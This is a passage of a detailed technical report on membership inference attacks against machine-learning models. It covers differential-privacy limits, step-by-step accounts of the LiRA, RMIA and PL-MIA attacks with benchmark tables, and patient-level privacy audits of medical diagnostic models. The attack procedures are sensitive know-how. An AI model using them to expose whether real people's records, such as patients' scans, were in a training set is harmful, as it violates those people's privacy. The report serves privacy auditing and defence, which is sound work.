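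This proves that a small gap cannot guarantee privacy, but it does not show that honestly trained models leak in the same way. The evidence on those models is less dramatic. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained networks on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images plus copies shifted by a few pixels, a standard way to reduce overfitting. With shifts of five pixels, accuracy on new images rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, the gap narrowed, and the attack that used the model's probabilities became weaker. But an attack that submitted shifted copies and checked which ones the model classified correctly became stronger, because the model had trained on those copies too.

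Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, found that the gap can also be a poor measure of how much a model leaks. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with label smoothing, which replaces each definite label with a slightly uncertain one. The gap rose only slightly, from 12.1 to 13.5 points, but the attack's advantage rose from 0.22 to 0.37.

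Khalil and colleagues' best network combined dropout with regularisation and reached 91.8% accuracy on new images, but the attack still had an advantage of 0.15. They treat this network as not overfitted, although its 99.9% accuracy on its training images suggests some overfitting. Even so, the advantage was nearly twice the 8-point gap between training and test accuracy. The members the attack identified most reliably were mostly unusual examples of their class, such as a cat behind a red net.

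### The limit from differential privacy

Under the basic guarantee of differential privacy, no attack's TPR can exceed e^ε times its FPR. In practice, developers usually get a slightly relaxed guarantee with a second number, δ (delta), which they typically set below one divided by the number of training records. For two training sets that differ in one record, the guarantee becomes:

Pr(outcome with one set) ≤ e^ε × Pr(outcome with the other) + δ

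Suppose the outcome is a model for which the attack classifies a given record as a member. The probability of this outcome is the attack's TPR if the record is in the training set, and its FPR if another record takes its place. The limit on attacks therefore includes the same extra term, δ: TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

When ε is 1 and FPR is 0.1%, TPR is at most 2.718 × 0.1% ≈ 0.27%, plus δ. A δ of 0.00001 adds 0.001 percentage points. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an attack that wrongly flags one non-member on average can correctly flag fewer than three members on average, so at most about 73% of the people it flags are members. This matches a general result in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (2024), that an attacker starting from even odds is right with probability at most 1/(1 + e^−ε). When ε is 5, the limit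 on TPR rises to 15%. When ε is above about 6.9, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer restricts TPR at this FPR.

The same argument applies to the chance of answering "non-member". *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that these limits on the two kinds of error are equivalent to the privacy guarantee. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues combined the limits in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020) to prove that the advantage is at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1). With ε at 1 and δ at 0, this is 0.46, while Yeom and colleagues' original bound gives 1.72, which is useless because the advantage can't exceed 1.

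The limit holds regardless of the attacker's computing power, even if the attacker knows every other training record. But it assumes that the training records are drawn independently from one population and that the non-members come from the same population. Humphries and colleagues give the example of a model trained on patients from one hospital in a city, with the other hospitals' patients as non-members. Differential privacy hides the effect of any single patient, but the model can still learn what is typical of that hospital, and an attack can use this to identify members. When the researchers split data into dissimilar clusters of members and non-members, attacks could reach perfect accuracy despite differentially private training. They stress that the guarantee itself still holds, but it does not prevent this kind of identification.

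When members and non-members come from the same population, simple attacks usually fall far short of the limit. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) tested a loss-threshold attack, at an FPR of 5%, on models trained on the purchase data. With ε at 1, the attack found 5.6% of members, compared with a limit of 13.6%. With ε at 10, it found 7.8%, even though the guarantee no longer limited the TPR.

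Developers have a strong reason to choose a large ε, because a small one can greatly reduce the model's accuracy. In Khalil and colleagues' tests on purchases, an ε of 2.38 cut the attack's advantage from 0.14 to 0.007, but the model's accuracy on new shoppers fell from 88% to 61%. Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed an ε above 100 to match the accuracy of undefended image models, though they lost much less accuracy when they started from a model already trained on other images. With an ε above 100, the only evidence of protection is that known attacks fail, and the loss threshold is a weak test, especially at low false-positive rates.

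## The likelihood ratio attack and the case for counting false accusations

The loss threshold is unreliable among the records it ranks as most likely to be members, where an attacker most needs it to be right. Carlini and colleagues showed this with an image classifier that was 92% accurate. They trained it on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The loss threshold reached a balanced accuracy of 60% against it, which suggests a real leak. But of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, slightly worse than random guessing. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members.

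The 60% therefore came mostly from recognising non-members. At every FPR below 20%, the attack found no more members than guessing would, and at an FPR of 0.1% it found none.

To show how an average can hide this, Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks:

- Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses about everyone else.
- Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about every user.

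Attack A and Attack B both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but Attack A exposes one person in a thousand with certainty, while an attacker using Attack B learns almost nothing about anyone. AUC has a similar weakness. Attack A's AUC is barely above 0.5, lower than the loss threshold's, yet more than half of the loss threshold's AUC comes from cut-offs with an FPR above 50%, which would be useless for accusing anyone.

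"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends reporting the true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with an ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which make results at low false positive rates visible. Researchers on spam and malware detection already count errors this way. Unlike precision, true and false positive rates don't depend on the share of members among the people tested, which an attacker often doesn't know.

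This standard suits an attacker who wants to expose members. It doesn't measure how reliably an attack identifies records that were not used in training. The loss threshold does this well, and it would matter to someone checking a company's claim that it had left their file out.

### Why each record needs its own cut-off

The loss threshold doesn't adjust for some records being much easier to predict than others, and neither does the shadow-model attack within a class. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and plotted the losses for individual images, separating models that had trained on the image from those that had not. Some images had a low loss whether or not the model had trained on them. Others had a high loss unless the model had trained on them, and some had a high loss even then.

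Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 99% for an ordinary photo of an aeroplane, whether or not it trained on that photo. For an odd photo of a cat, it gives 10% without training on the photo and 90% after training on it. An attacker who sees 99% for the aeroplane and 90% for the cat should suspect only the cat. But the loss threshold ranks the aeroplane as the more likely member, because its loss is 0.01 and the cat's is 0.11.

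As in the tests by Khalil and colleagues, unusual records tended to be the most exposed. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 images from elsewhere to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. For each image, they measured the gap between the results with and without training on it, relative to the spread of those results. Correctly labelled pictures from another collection were somewhat more exposed than ordinary CIFAR-10 images. CIFAR-10 images with random, usually wrong labels were far more exposed, because a model would rarely give an image such a label without having trained on it. An average over all records hides these differences, which is another reason to score patients individually, as Knolle and colleagues do.

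### The attack step by step

The *likelihood ratio attack*, or *LiRA*, tests which of two explanations better fits the target model's output: that the model trained on the record, or that it did not. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical theorem from 1933, shows that the best test at any given FPR compares how probable the evidence is under each explanation. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a whole neural network, so LiRA uses a single number, the model's confidence in the correct label.

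1. The attacker trains shadow models on random samples of similar data. Half of them train on the record in question and half do not.
2. The attacker asks each shadow model for its probability *p* for the record's correct label and converts it with the *logit* function, φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 2.9 and 99.9% becomes 6.9.
3. The attacker fits one normal curve to the values from models that trained on the record and another to the values from models that did not. Each curve needs only a mean and a standard deviation.
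4. The attacker queries the target model and converts its probability in the same way.
5. The attacker divides the height of the first curve at this value by the height of the second. If the ratio is above a chosen cut-off, the answer is "member".

The attack converts probabilities to the logit scale because probabilities don't follow a normal curve. They bunch up near 0 and 1, so 99% and 99.99% look almost the same. On the logit scale, these two become 4.6 and 9.2, and one record's values across many models roughly follow a normal curve.

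Suppose the shadow models that trained on a record have a mean of 4, the others have a mean of 1, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The target gives the correct label a probability of 97%, which converts to 3.5. This is 0.5 from the first mean and 2.5 from the second, so:

ratio = e^(−0.5²/2) / e^(−2.5²/2) = e^(−0.125) / e^(−3.125) = e³ ≈ 20

The output is about 20 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it wasn't. An attacker who started with even odds should now be about 95% sure that the record was in the data, and one who started out thinking there was a 1% chance should be about 17% sure.

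For an easier record, the same 97% confidence can be evidence against membership. If the means are 5 with the record in the training data and 4.5 without it, the ratio is about 0.5. The attacker uses one cut-off for the ratio, which amounts to a different confidence cut-off for each record.

The attacker can use the same shadow models to test every record. Carlini and colleagues did this with 256 models, each trained on a random half of a dataset, with the halves chosen so that exactly 128 models trained on each record. At six minutes per CIFAR model, training all 256 one after another takes about 26 hours.

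The attack can also query the models with flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image, an approach taken from Choquette-Choo and colleagues. Using 18 versions of each image instead of one raised the TPR from 5.6% to 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1%, and using all 162 possible versions did not raise it further.

This *online* form of the attack requires shadow models trained on the record, so the attacker must train more of them for each new record. The *offline* form takes less compute. The attacker trains all the shadow models in advance, without the record, and estimates how often a non-member would get a value at least as high as the target's. In the example above, 3.5 is 2.5 standard deviations above the non-member mean, and a non-member would get a value that high about 0.6% of the time.

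### Re-scoring the earlier attacks

Earlier attacks had already used a separate cut-off for each record. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) set the cut-off midway between the record's average loss in shadow models trained with it and its average loss in those trained without it. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (Watson, Guo and colleagues, 2021) used only the average loss in models trained without the record. *A Pragmatic Approach to Membership Inferences on Machine Learning Models* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2020) attacked only records unlike any others and made no confident guesses about the rest.

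Carlini and colleagues re-ran these and several other attacks on the same models, with 256 shadow models for the attacks that use them. The image classifiers labeled all their training images correctly, but their accuracy on new images was about 90% for CIFAR-10 and 60% for CIFAR-100. The third target was a small GPT-2 language model, trained for 20 passes over half a million sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In the table, "BA" is balanced accuracy, and the TPR is measured at an FPR of 0.1%, where guessing would give a TPR of 0.1%.

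| Attack | CIFAR-10: BA | CIFAR-10: TPR | CIFAR-100: BA | CIFAR-100: TPR | WikiText: BA | WikiText: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Shadow models with attack classifier (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% | – | – |
| Unusual records only (Long and colleagues) | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% | – | – |
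| Cut-off from models without the record (Watson and colleagues) | 59.1% | 1.3% | 70.1% | 5.4% | 65.4% | 1.1% |
| Cut-off at the midpoint (Sablayrolles and colleagues) | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% | 65.7% | 1.0% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% | 65.6% | 1.4% |

Balanced accuracy and the share of members found at the low FPR can rank attacks in opposite orders. On CIFAR-100, the loss threshold has a balanced accuracy of 78% but finds no members at the low FPR, while the attack by Long and colleagues has a balanced accuracy barely above chance but finds 4.7% of them. At the same FPR, LiRA finds about four times as many members as the next best attack on both image datasets. On WikiText it finds only slightly more, and its balanced accuracy is slightly lower than that of the midpoint attack.

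The researchers also built LiRA from the loss threshold one change at a time to see which parts mattered. They measured the true positive rate of each version at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With a cut-off for each record | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| And logit values instead of losses | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| And normal curves | 5.6% | 24.1% |
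| And altered copies of the image | 8.4% | 27.6% |

Without a separate cut-off for each record, the logit values and altered copies together reached only 0.1% on CIFAR-10. The normal curves help because they account for spread. A small rise is strong evidence of membership for a record that gets nearly the same value from every model trained without it, but weak evidence for a record whose values vary widely. On CIFAR-100, switching to logit values made the attack worse until the researchers added the curves.

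Leakage was again only loosely related to the generalisation gap. Some pairs of CIFAR-10 models with the same gap differed a hundredfold in how many members LiRA found. Access to the model's internals didn't help at low FPRs. Adding the size of the model's gradient, which measures how strongly a record would still change the weights, raised only the AUC.

### What one accusation is worth

Applying the precision formula given earlier to LiRA's CIFAR-10 results gives the chance that an accusation is correct. The second column uses the TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1%. The third uses a stricter cut-off, with a TPR of 2.2% at an FPR of 0.001%.

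| Share of candidates who are members | Precision at FPR 0.1% | Precision at FPR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 46% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 69% |

If 1,000 of 100,000 candidates are members, the attacker at the looser cut-off would correctly accuse 84 people and wrongly accuse 99. If only 100 are members, the attacker would correctly accuse about 8 and wrongly accuse 100.

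The figures for the stricter cut-off are much less certain. With 25,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.001% is a quarter of an image, so for a single target model the cut-off has to be just above the highest-scoring non-member. Placing it there requires knowing which images are non-members, and only an auditor who trained the model would know that, not an outside attacker.

Jebreel and Sánchez tested how the attack performs when the attacker has to choose the cut-off from shadow models alone. They trained 256 CIFAR-10 models with each of three recipes and used each model once as the target. The first recipe followed the original LiRA experiments. The second added stronger measures against overfitting, including dropout and more varied alterations of the training images. The third also started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The attacker aimed for an FPR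 of 0.001%.

| Training recipe | Accuracy on new images | TPR | Precision, 50% members | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.6% | 4.0% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 0.2% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| The same, starting from an ImageNet network | 97.0% | 0.1% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

The missing knowledge about non-members weakened the attack on the original models only slightly. Better training weakened the attack far more and also made the models more accurate. Even with the cut-off set on the target's own data, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 10.3% to 2.7% with the second recipe and 0.5% with the third.

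The average precision in the bottom right corner is misleading by itself, because its standard deviation is 45 percentage points. Nearly all of the attacker's accusations would be right against some models and wrong against others, and the attacker could not easily tell which kind of model they faced. The third recipe's results apply only to the CIFAR-10 images, since the researchers did not test whether the ImageNet pictures leaked.

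### Why better training helped so much

Overfitting in the original CIFAR-10 models was much clearer in their loss than in their accuracy. Their average loss was 71 times as high on new images as on training images, while their accuracy was 93.6% on new images and 99.9% on training images. They classified most new images correctly with ordinary confidence and their training images correctly with extreme confidence, and LiRA detects this difference. The second recipe cut the loss ratio to 1.9 while barely changing the accuracy. Jebreel and Sánchez suggest that developers monitor this ratio, which they can calculate without running an attack.

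*On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical account of this. A model is *overconfident* if it is right less often than its probabilities imply, for example if it is right on only 80% of the predictions it makes with 95% confidence. Training tends to produce this excess confidence on members in particular. Equally overconfident models can differ in how much they leak. If the correct label is hard for any model to predict from the input, as with a blurred photo, a model tends to be unsure about members and non-members alike, which makes them harder for an attacker to tell apart.

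These results seem to conflict with those of Carlini and colleagues, who found that their more accurate CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack, as were their larger ones. But they compared networks trained from scratch, and none had the combination of measures that Jebreel and Sánchez tried. Accuracy by itself does not seem to cause or prevent leakage, which depends on how the developer achieved that accuracy. The original attack also worked on models that Carlini's team had not trained. Against a public CIFAR-10 network, it found about 5% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, and about 4% when the shadow models had a different architecture from the network's.

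Carlini and colleagues also tested LiRA on models trained with differential privacy. Very small amounts of noise made the attack no better than guessing, even though ε was too large for the formal guarantee to be meaningful. LiRA's failure is better evidence that such weak settings protect against membership inference than the failure of a loss threshold, but they call it preliminary. The protected models were also much less accurate, with accuracy between 63% and 77% at the first noise setting they tried.

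### Different runs flag different records

An auditor might want to use LiRA to find the people most at risk and remove their records. Jebreel and Sánchez tested whether this would work by repeating their CIFAR-10 experiment twelve times, changing only the random seeds. At a target FPR of 0.001%, about half of the images flagged in either of two runs were flagged in both. Across all twelve runs, the attack flagged 4,833 images at least once, but only 367 of them every time. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* reports similarly low consistency for both forms of LiRA with 20 shadow models.

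LiRA's ranking of the images is more stable. Jebreel and Sánchez found that two runs shared, on average, 330 of their 500 most exposed images. Of the images that dropped out of this top 1% in some run, about 90% were still in the top 6%. An auditor would therefore do better to protect a broad group of high-ranking records than the few that one run flags.

This inconsistency is more of a problem for auditors than for the people accused. Two models trained with different seeds memorise somewhat different records, so an accusation based on one model can be correct even if it would not hold for another. But a person who learns that one audit did not flag them has little reason to feel safe when the developer retrains the model.

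### Shadow data and normal curves

In the main LiRA experiments, the training sets for the shadow models and the target came from the same pool of images and overlapped. A real attacker would probably have none of the target's training data, apart from the record being tested. Carlini and colleagues tested whether the overlap mattered using CINIC-10, a larger collection that combines CIFAR-10 with similar ImageNet pictures. The offline attack did equally well when the shadow models' data did not overlap with the target's. It found fewer members when the target was trained on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models only on the ImageNet pictures.

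The attacker can also be wrong about how the developer trained the model. Using a similar but not identical architecture, or a different training algorithm, made little difference to the attack's success. It mattered most whether the attacker correctly guessed which altered copies of examples the developer had added to the training data.

The normal curves are an approximation, and LiRA relies on their tails, where there is the least data to check them. But without assuming a curve, an attacker has to count how many shadow models gave a more extreme value, and with 256 models that method cannot aim for an FPR below about 0.4%. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the approximation for a newer attack that uses the same curves, sorting CIFAR-10 images into thirds by how closely their values followed a normal curve. The attack was weaker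 where the fit was worse, but it still worked. At an FPR of 0.1%, it found 9.6% of members in the best-fitting third and 7.5% in the worst.

### RMIA: fewer shadow models

A more serious objection is that LiRA requires training many shadow models. It estimates two means and two standard deviations for each record, and a standard deviation estimated from two or three models is mostly noise. Carlini and colleagues found that the attack deteriorates quickly with fewer than 64 shadow models, although with one standard deviation shared across all records, 16 models did nearly as well as the full attack. Training even 16 may be impractical when the models are large, and language models are especially expensive to retrain.

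Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed an attack that can work with a single shadow model. They named it *RMIA*, for robust membership inference attack. It avoids standard deviations and compares the record with other people's records. The offline form works as follows, with invented probabilities:

1. The target model gives the record's correct label a probability of 0.97. Shadow models that did not train on the record give it 0.60 on average.
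2. The attacker estimates what the average would be if half the shadow models had trained on the record, using ½ × [(1 + a) × 0.60 + (1 − a)]. The attacker chooses *a*, and a value of 0.3 gives 0.74.
3. The attacker divides 0.97 by 0.74 and gets 1.31, so the target is 31% more confident than expected.
4. The attacker calculates the same kind of ratio for a few thousand random records from the population.
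5. The record's score is the share of these records that it beats. In the simplest version, it beats another record if its ratio is at least as high. A stricter version requires it to be higher by some factor γ (gamma).
6. The attacker answers "member" if the score is above a cut-off. In the simplest version, a cut-off of 0.999 should give an FPR of about 0.1%, because a typical non-member has a 0.1% chance of ranking that high among other non-members.

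The table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.01%. With one shadow model, both attacks are offline. With four, only LiRA has the advantage of shadow models trained on the record. With 254, both attacks have that advantage.

| Shadow models | LiRA: AUC | LiRA: TPR | RMIA: AUC | RMIA: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.5% | 0.69 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.4% | 0.71 | 2.9% |
| 254 | 0.72 | 3.4% | 0.72 | 4.3% |

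RMIA clearly outperforms LiRA with few shadow models, but its lead becomes small as more are added. On CIFAR-100 with 254 shadow models, LiRA had a slightly higher AUC and RMIA had a slightly higher TPR. The TPR difference, 11.4% against 10.9%, is well within the variation between target models.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues also found that offline LiRA was much weaker than Carlini and colleagues had reported, even when run with the original code. Carlini and colleagues reported TPRs of 7.1% for the offline attack and 8.4% for the online one at an FPR of 0.1%. Jebreel and Sánchez got 3.3% and 10.3% on similar models. Using the offline attack to save compute therefore seems to reduce the TPR much more than the original paper suggests.

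RMIA also did better than LiRA when the non-members came from a different dataset than the members. With members from CIFAR-10 and non-members from CINIC-10, offline LiRA did little better than guessing, even with 127 shadow models. This matters to an attacker who extracts training data by generating many candidates and using membership inference to pick out the real ones, since most of the candidates will look unlike the training data.

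In the simplest version of RMIA, comparing a record with others cannot change the order in which the attack ranks records for a given model, because a record with a higher ratio always beats at least as many others. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) supports this with a proof that this version is equivalent to BASE, an attack that makes no queries with population records. The comparison still helps in choosing a cut-off. Zarifzadeh and colleagues credit it with much of RMIA's strength, but the gain with few shadow models more likely comes from relying on an average, which takes fewer models to estimate than a spread.

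### The pairwise likelihood attack of September 2026

Niu and colleagues combined the two approaches in an attack named PL-MIA. The attacker calculates the logarithm of LiRA's ratio for the record and for many random population records, then takes the difference between the record's value and each of the others. For each difference, the attacker works out the probability *p* that two non-members would differ by at least that much in the same direction. Where RMIA would count each comparison as a win or a loss, PL-MIA converts *p* to tan((0.5 − p) × π) and averages the results. A *p* of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.01 becomes about 32 and 0.001 becomes about 318, so a few extreme differences can dominate the score.

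These are TPRs at an FPR of 0.01%, with 254 shadow models except in the last row.

| Dataset | LiRA | RMIA | PL-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.3% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| CINIC-10 | 4.8% | 6.8% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.6% | 12.7% | 16.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 4 shadow models | 3.7% | 3.8% | 0.01% |

The new attack is clearly ahead only on CIFAR-100, and it performs very poorly with four shadow models because it needs LiRA's standard deviations. Sharing information between altered copies of an image raised the last figure to 0.7%. On CIFAR-100, PL-MIA needed roughly 32 to 64 shadow models to match RMIA.

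The reason for its gains is also unclear. Niu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over LiRA to the comparison with population records. In their CIFAR-10 test with no false positives, adding a count of wins raised the TPR from 2.0% to 3.3%, and the new averaging raised it only to 3.4%. But by their own theorem, counting wins does not change the TPR when both normal curves are equally wide. As with RMIA, a record whose own ratio is higher gets a higher score against the same population records, so the comparison should not reorder the records. Some other difference between the two implementations may account for the gain.

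PL-MIA's more practical benefit is that an attacker who doesn't know the target's non-members can use a formula to calculate the cut-off for any desired FPR, without extra data. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, which they aren't, because they all involve the same record. The actual FPR was still below the intended one in the experiments on all three image datasets. But these target models had trained without altered copies of their images and classified almost all of their training images correctly. The experiments therefore don't show whether the formula would hold for the better-trained models that made LiRA's cut-offs unreliable.

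*Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) shows that RMIA and LiRA are two ends of one family of attacks, which differ in how much they estimate about each record. It recommends a simple attack when there are few shadow models and a more detailed one when there are many. Brännvall's attack, BaVarIA, starts from a prior guess about each record's spread and adjusts it as more shadow models become available. In the offline setting, it beat LiRA in 10 of 12 tests.

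## Patients in medical diagnostic models

The TPR at a low FPR measures how many members an attacker can confidently identify, but it is still an average over a whole dataset, so it can hide a complete loss of privacy for one person. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd "defence" that outputs 1 if one particular person's record was in the training data and 0 if not, and reveals nothing about anyone else. That person has no privacy, yet in a test on 50,000 records an attack on this defence would look no better than guessing. Adding more records would make the defence look even safer.

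Ordinary models show a milder version of this. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure LiRA's success on each image. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack detected the most exposed image in 99.9% of the models that had trained on it. Across the whole dataset, it detected 4% of training images at the same FPR. The most exposed images included people labelled "truck", a bird on a car and an aeroplane without wings.

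Few auditors can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues suggest planting *canaries*, records that imitate the most exposed ones, and measuring the attack's success on those alone. With 500 mislabelled images as canaries, 64 models were enough to get close to the result for the single most exposed image. When tested this way with attacks adapted to each defence, five privacy defences leaked about ten times as much as standard tests had suggested.

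Canaries estimate the worst case, but they don't show which real people are at risk. In a study published in *Nature* in June 2026, Knolle and colleagues set out to measure the risk to every patient in seven medical datasets.

### A score for each record and each patient

| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions |
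| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | 14 chest conditions |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin photos | Unknown | Benign, malignant or not a growth |
| FairVision | 28,542 eye scans | 28,542 | Type and stage of eye disease |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | Heart conditions |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency visits | 201,213 | Admission to hospital |

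The audit treats each dataset in the same way:

1. The researchers train 200 target models, each on all the records of a random half of the patients. Every patient is a member for 100 models and a non-member for the other 100.
2. For each record, they collect each model's confidence in the correct label and convert it to the logit scale, as in LiRA.
3. They calculate the mean and variance of these values for the 100 models that trained on the record, and again for the 100 that did not.
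4. They combine these four numbers into a *record-level AUC*.
5. The patient's score, or *patient-level AUC*, is the highest AUC among their records.

The formula in step 4 assumes that both sets of values follow normal curves:

AUC = Φ((mean with − mean without) / √(variance with + variance without))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The record from the LiRA example has a mean of 4 in models that trained on it, a mean of 1 in the others, and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so its AUC is Φ(3/√2) = Φ(2.12), or about 0.98. For the easier record, with means of 5 and 4.5, the AUC is 0.64.

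A record-level AUC is the chance that a model trained on a particular record is more confident about it than a model that was not. The AUCs earlier in this report instead compare different records under one model.

Knolle and colleagues call an AUC of 0.95 or more near-perfect, which is a generous description. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 means a TPR of 50% at an FPR of 1%. At that cut-off, if only 1% of the people under suspicion were members, about a third of the accusations would be correct. An attacker who started with even odds and used the most accurate cut-off would be right about 88% of the time. With an AUC of 0.99, the TPR at an FPR of 1% is 83%.

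In early experiments, the researchers split the data by record rather than by patient, so a model that had not trained on one of a patient's X-rays had often trained on a similar one. This made patients with several similar records look safer than they were.

The models were also better than many in early membership inference studies. The researchers tuned them for accuracy on new patients, varied the training images, and kept the version of each model that generalised best. The models' diagnostic AUCs on new data ranged from 0.82 to 0.94. To save computing time, however, the researchers used mostly small networks, with about 1.5 million weights, and images only 64 pixels wide.

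### Near chance on average

When Knolle and colleagues scored LiRA over all records at once, as is usual, it did little better than guessing. When they scored it for each patient, a small group in every dataset was highly exposed, while most patients had scores close to 0.5. The smallest network for skin photos had no images at 0.95 or more, so "highly exposed" does not always mean a score that high.

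Knolle and colleagues conclude that audits should report results for each person who contributed data, and that even the TPR at an FPR of 0.01% is not enough. Patients and hospitals need different figures. A patient deciding whether to contribute a scan usually can't tell whether it is unusual, so the share of patients who are highly exposed is a fair summary of that patient's risk. A hospital about to release a model can find out who the highly exposed patients are, but would have no reason to look for them if it saw only an average.

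Knolle and colleagues call their work the first patient-level privacy audit of medical AI in one place and "one of the first" in another. The second description is safer, because *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) had already run a patient-level attack on ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on hospital notes, by pooling each patient's notes. The attack's AUC was 0.90 for single notes and 0.99 for patients. But those AUCs are averages over many patients, whereas Knolle and colleagues score each patient separately.

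### Could the method exaggerate the risk?

With 100 models in each group, chance moves the AUC of an unexposed record by about 0.04 in either direction. Among unexposed records, taking the maximum then selects the one with the largest upward error. A patient with 20 unexposed records would score about 0.57 on average if the errors were independent. Patients in EMBED have about 19 mammograms each.

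In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) applied the 200-model design to chest X-rays and measured this effect by assigning membership at random, so that no patient had any real exposure. Even then, 1% of patients scored above about 0.61, so chance can explain scores around 0.6 but not scores of 0.95.

Scoring by the maximum does more harm to comparisons between patients. In Askari and Golnari's main experiments, the number of X-rays per patient explained 19% to 33% of the variation in these scores. It explained at most 4% when they scored patients by their average record or one random record, except with one type of model. The scoring is therefore most of the reason that patients with more X-rays appear to face much greater risk under the maximum.

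Fitzpatrick 17k has no patient identifiers, so Knolle and colleagues treated each skin photo as a separate patient. With one photo per patient, taking the maximum can't have inflated the scores. If some people contributed several photos, the scores probably understate their exposure, because similar photos could end up in both the training data and the held-out data.

A stricter audit would allow for estimation error before calling anyone exposed. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) does this by reporting the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for each record's AUC. Its model takes the data as input with each query instead of being trained on them, so the researchers could compare 4,000 random halves of the data without retraining the model.

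Assuming normal curves is a smaller concern here than in LiRA's strictest tests, because an AUC depends less on the far tails. Askari and Golnari found that the formula agreed with AUCs they calculated directly from the models' outputs. In a September follow-up, *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) used a statistical test that assumes no particular curve. The test found many records with a significant difference in predictions when they divided the models by whether the patient was in the training data, but none when they divided the models at random.

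The share of training records whose predictions changed significantly depended heavily on the type of model. On the emergency records, it was 94% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, 3.6% for a neural network, and 0.8% for logistic regression. A significant change can still be too small for an attacker to use, so these percentages don't measure how many patients an attacker could identify.

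### Larger models

For the skin photos, Knolle and colleagues repeated the audit with four kinds of network.

| Network | Share of photos with an AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|
| Small residual network (WRN-28-2) | None |
| Larger residual network (WRN-40-4) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16), 64-pixel images | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same transformer, 128-pixel images | 1 in 10 |

In a dataset of this size, these shares are roughly 2, 17 and 1,650 photos. The last network was also much better at diagnosis than the residual networks. It had started from weights trained on more than 14 million ordinary photos.

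Knolle and colleagues attribute the increase to capacity, meaning how much a model can learn. But the largest jump, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, came from giving the same design larger images, which adds hardly any weights. They also trained every network with settings chosen for the smallest one, so size is only one of several possible causes. On CheXpert, exposure also grew with larger models, though it stayed lower, and the transformers were worse at diagnosis than the residual networks, so patients took on more risk for no benefit.

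### Feldman's argument for memorising rare cases

To explain why better models might leak more, Knolle and colleagues cite the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman's 2020 theory that a model may have to memorise rare cases to be as accurate as possible.

Many kinds of data have a *long tail*, meaning that a few types of case are common and a very large number are rare. Suppose a training set of 10,000 X-rays contains 1,000 that are each the only example of a rare type. If each of these types occurs in about 1 in 10,000 future patients, together they account for about 10% of future patients. A model that fits each lone example has a chance of diagnosing these patients correctly, while a model that learns only patterns shared by several records will get many of them wrong.

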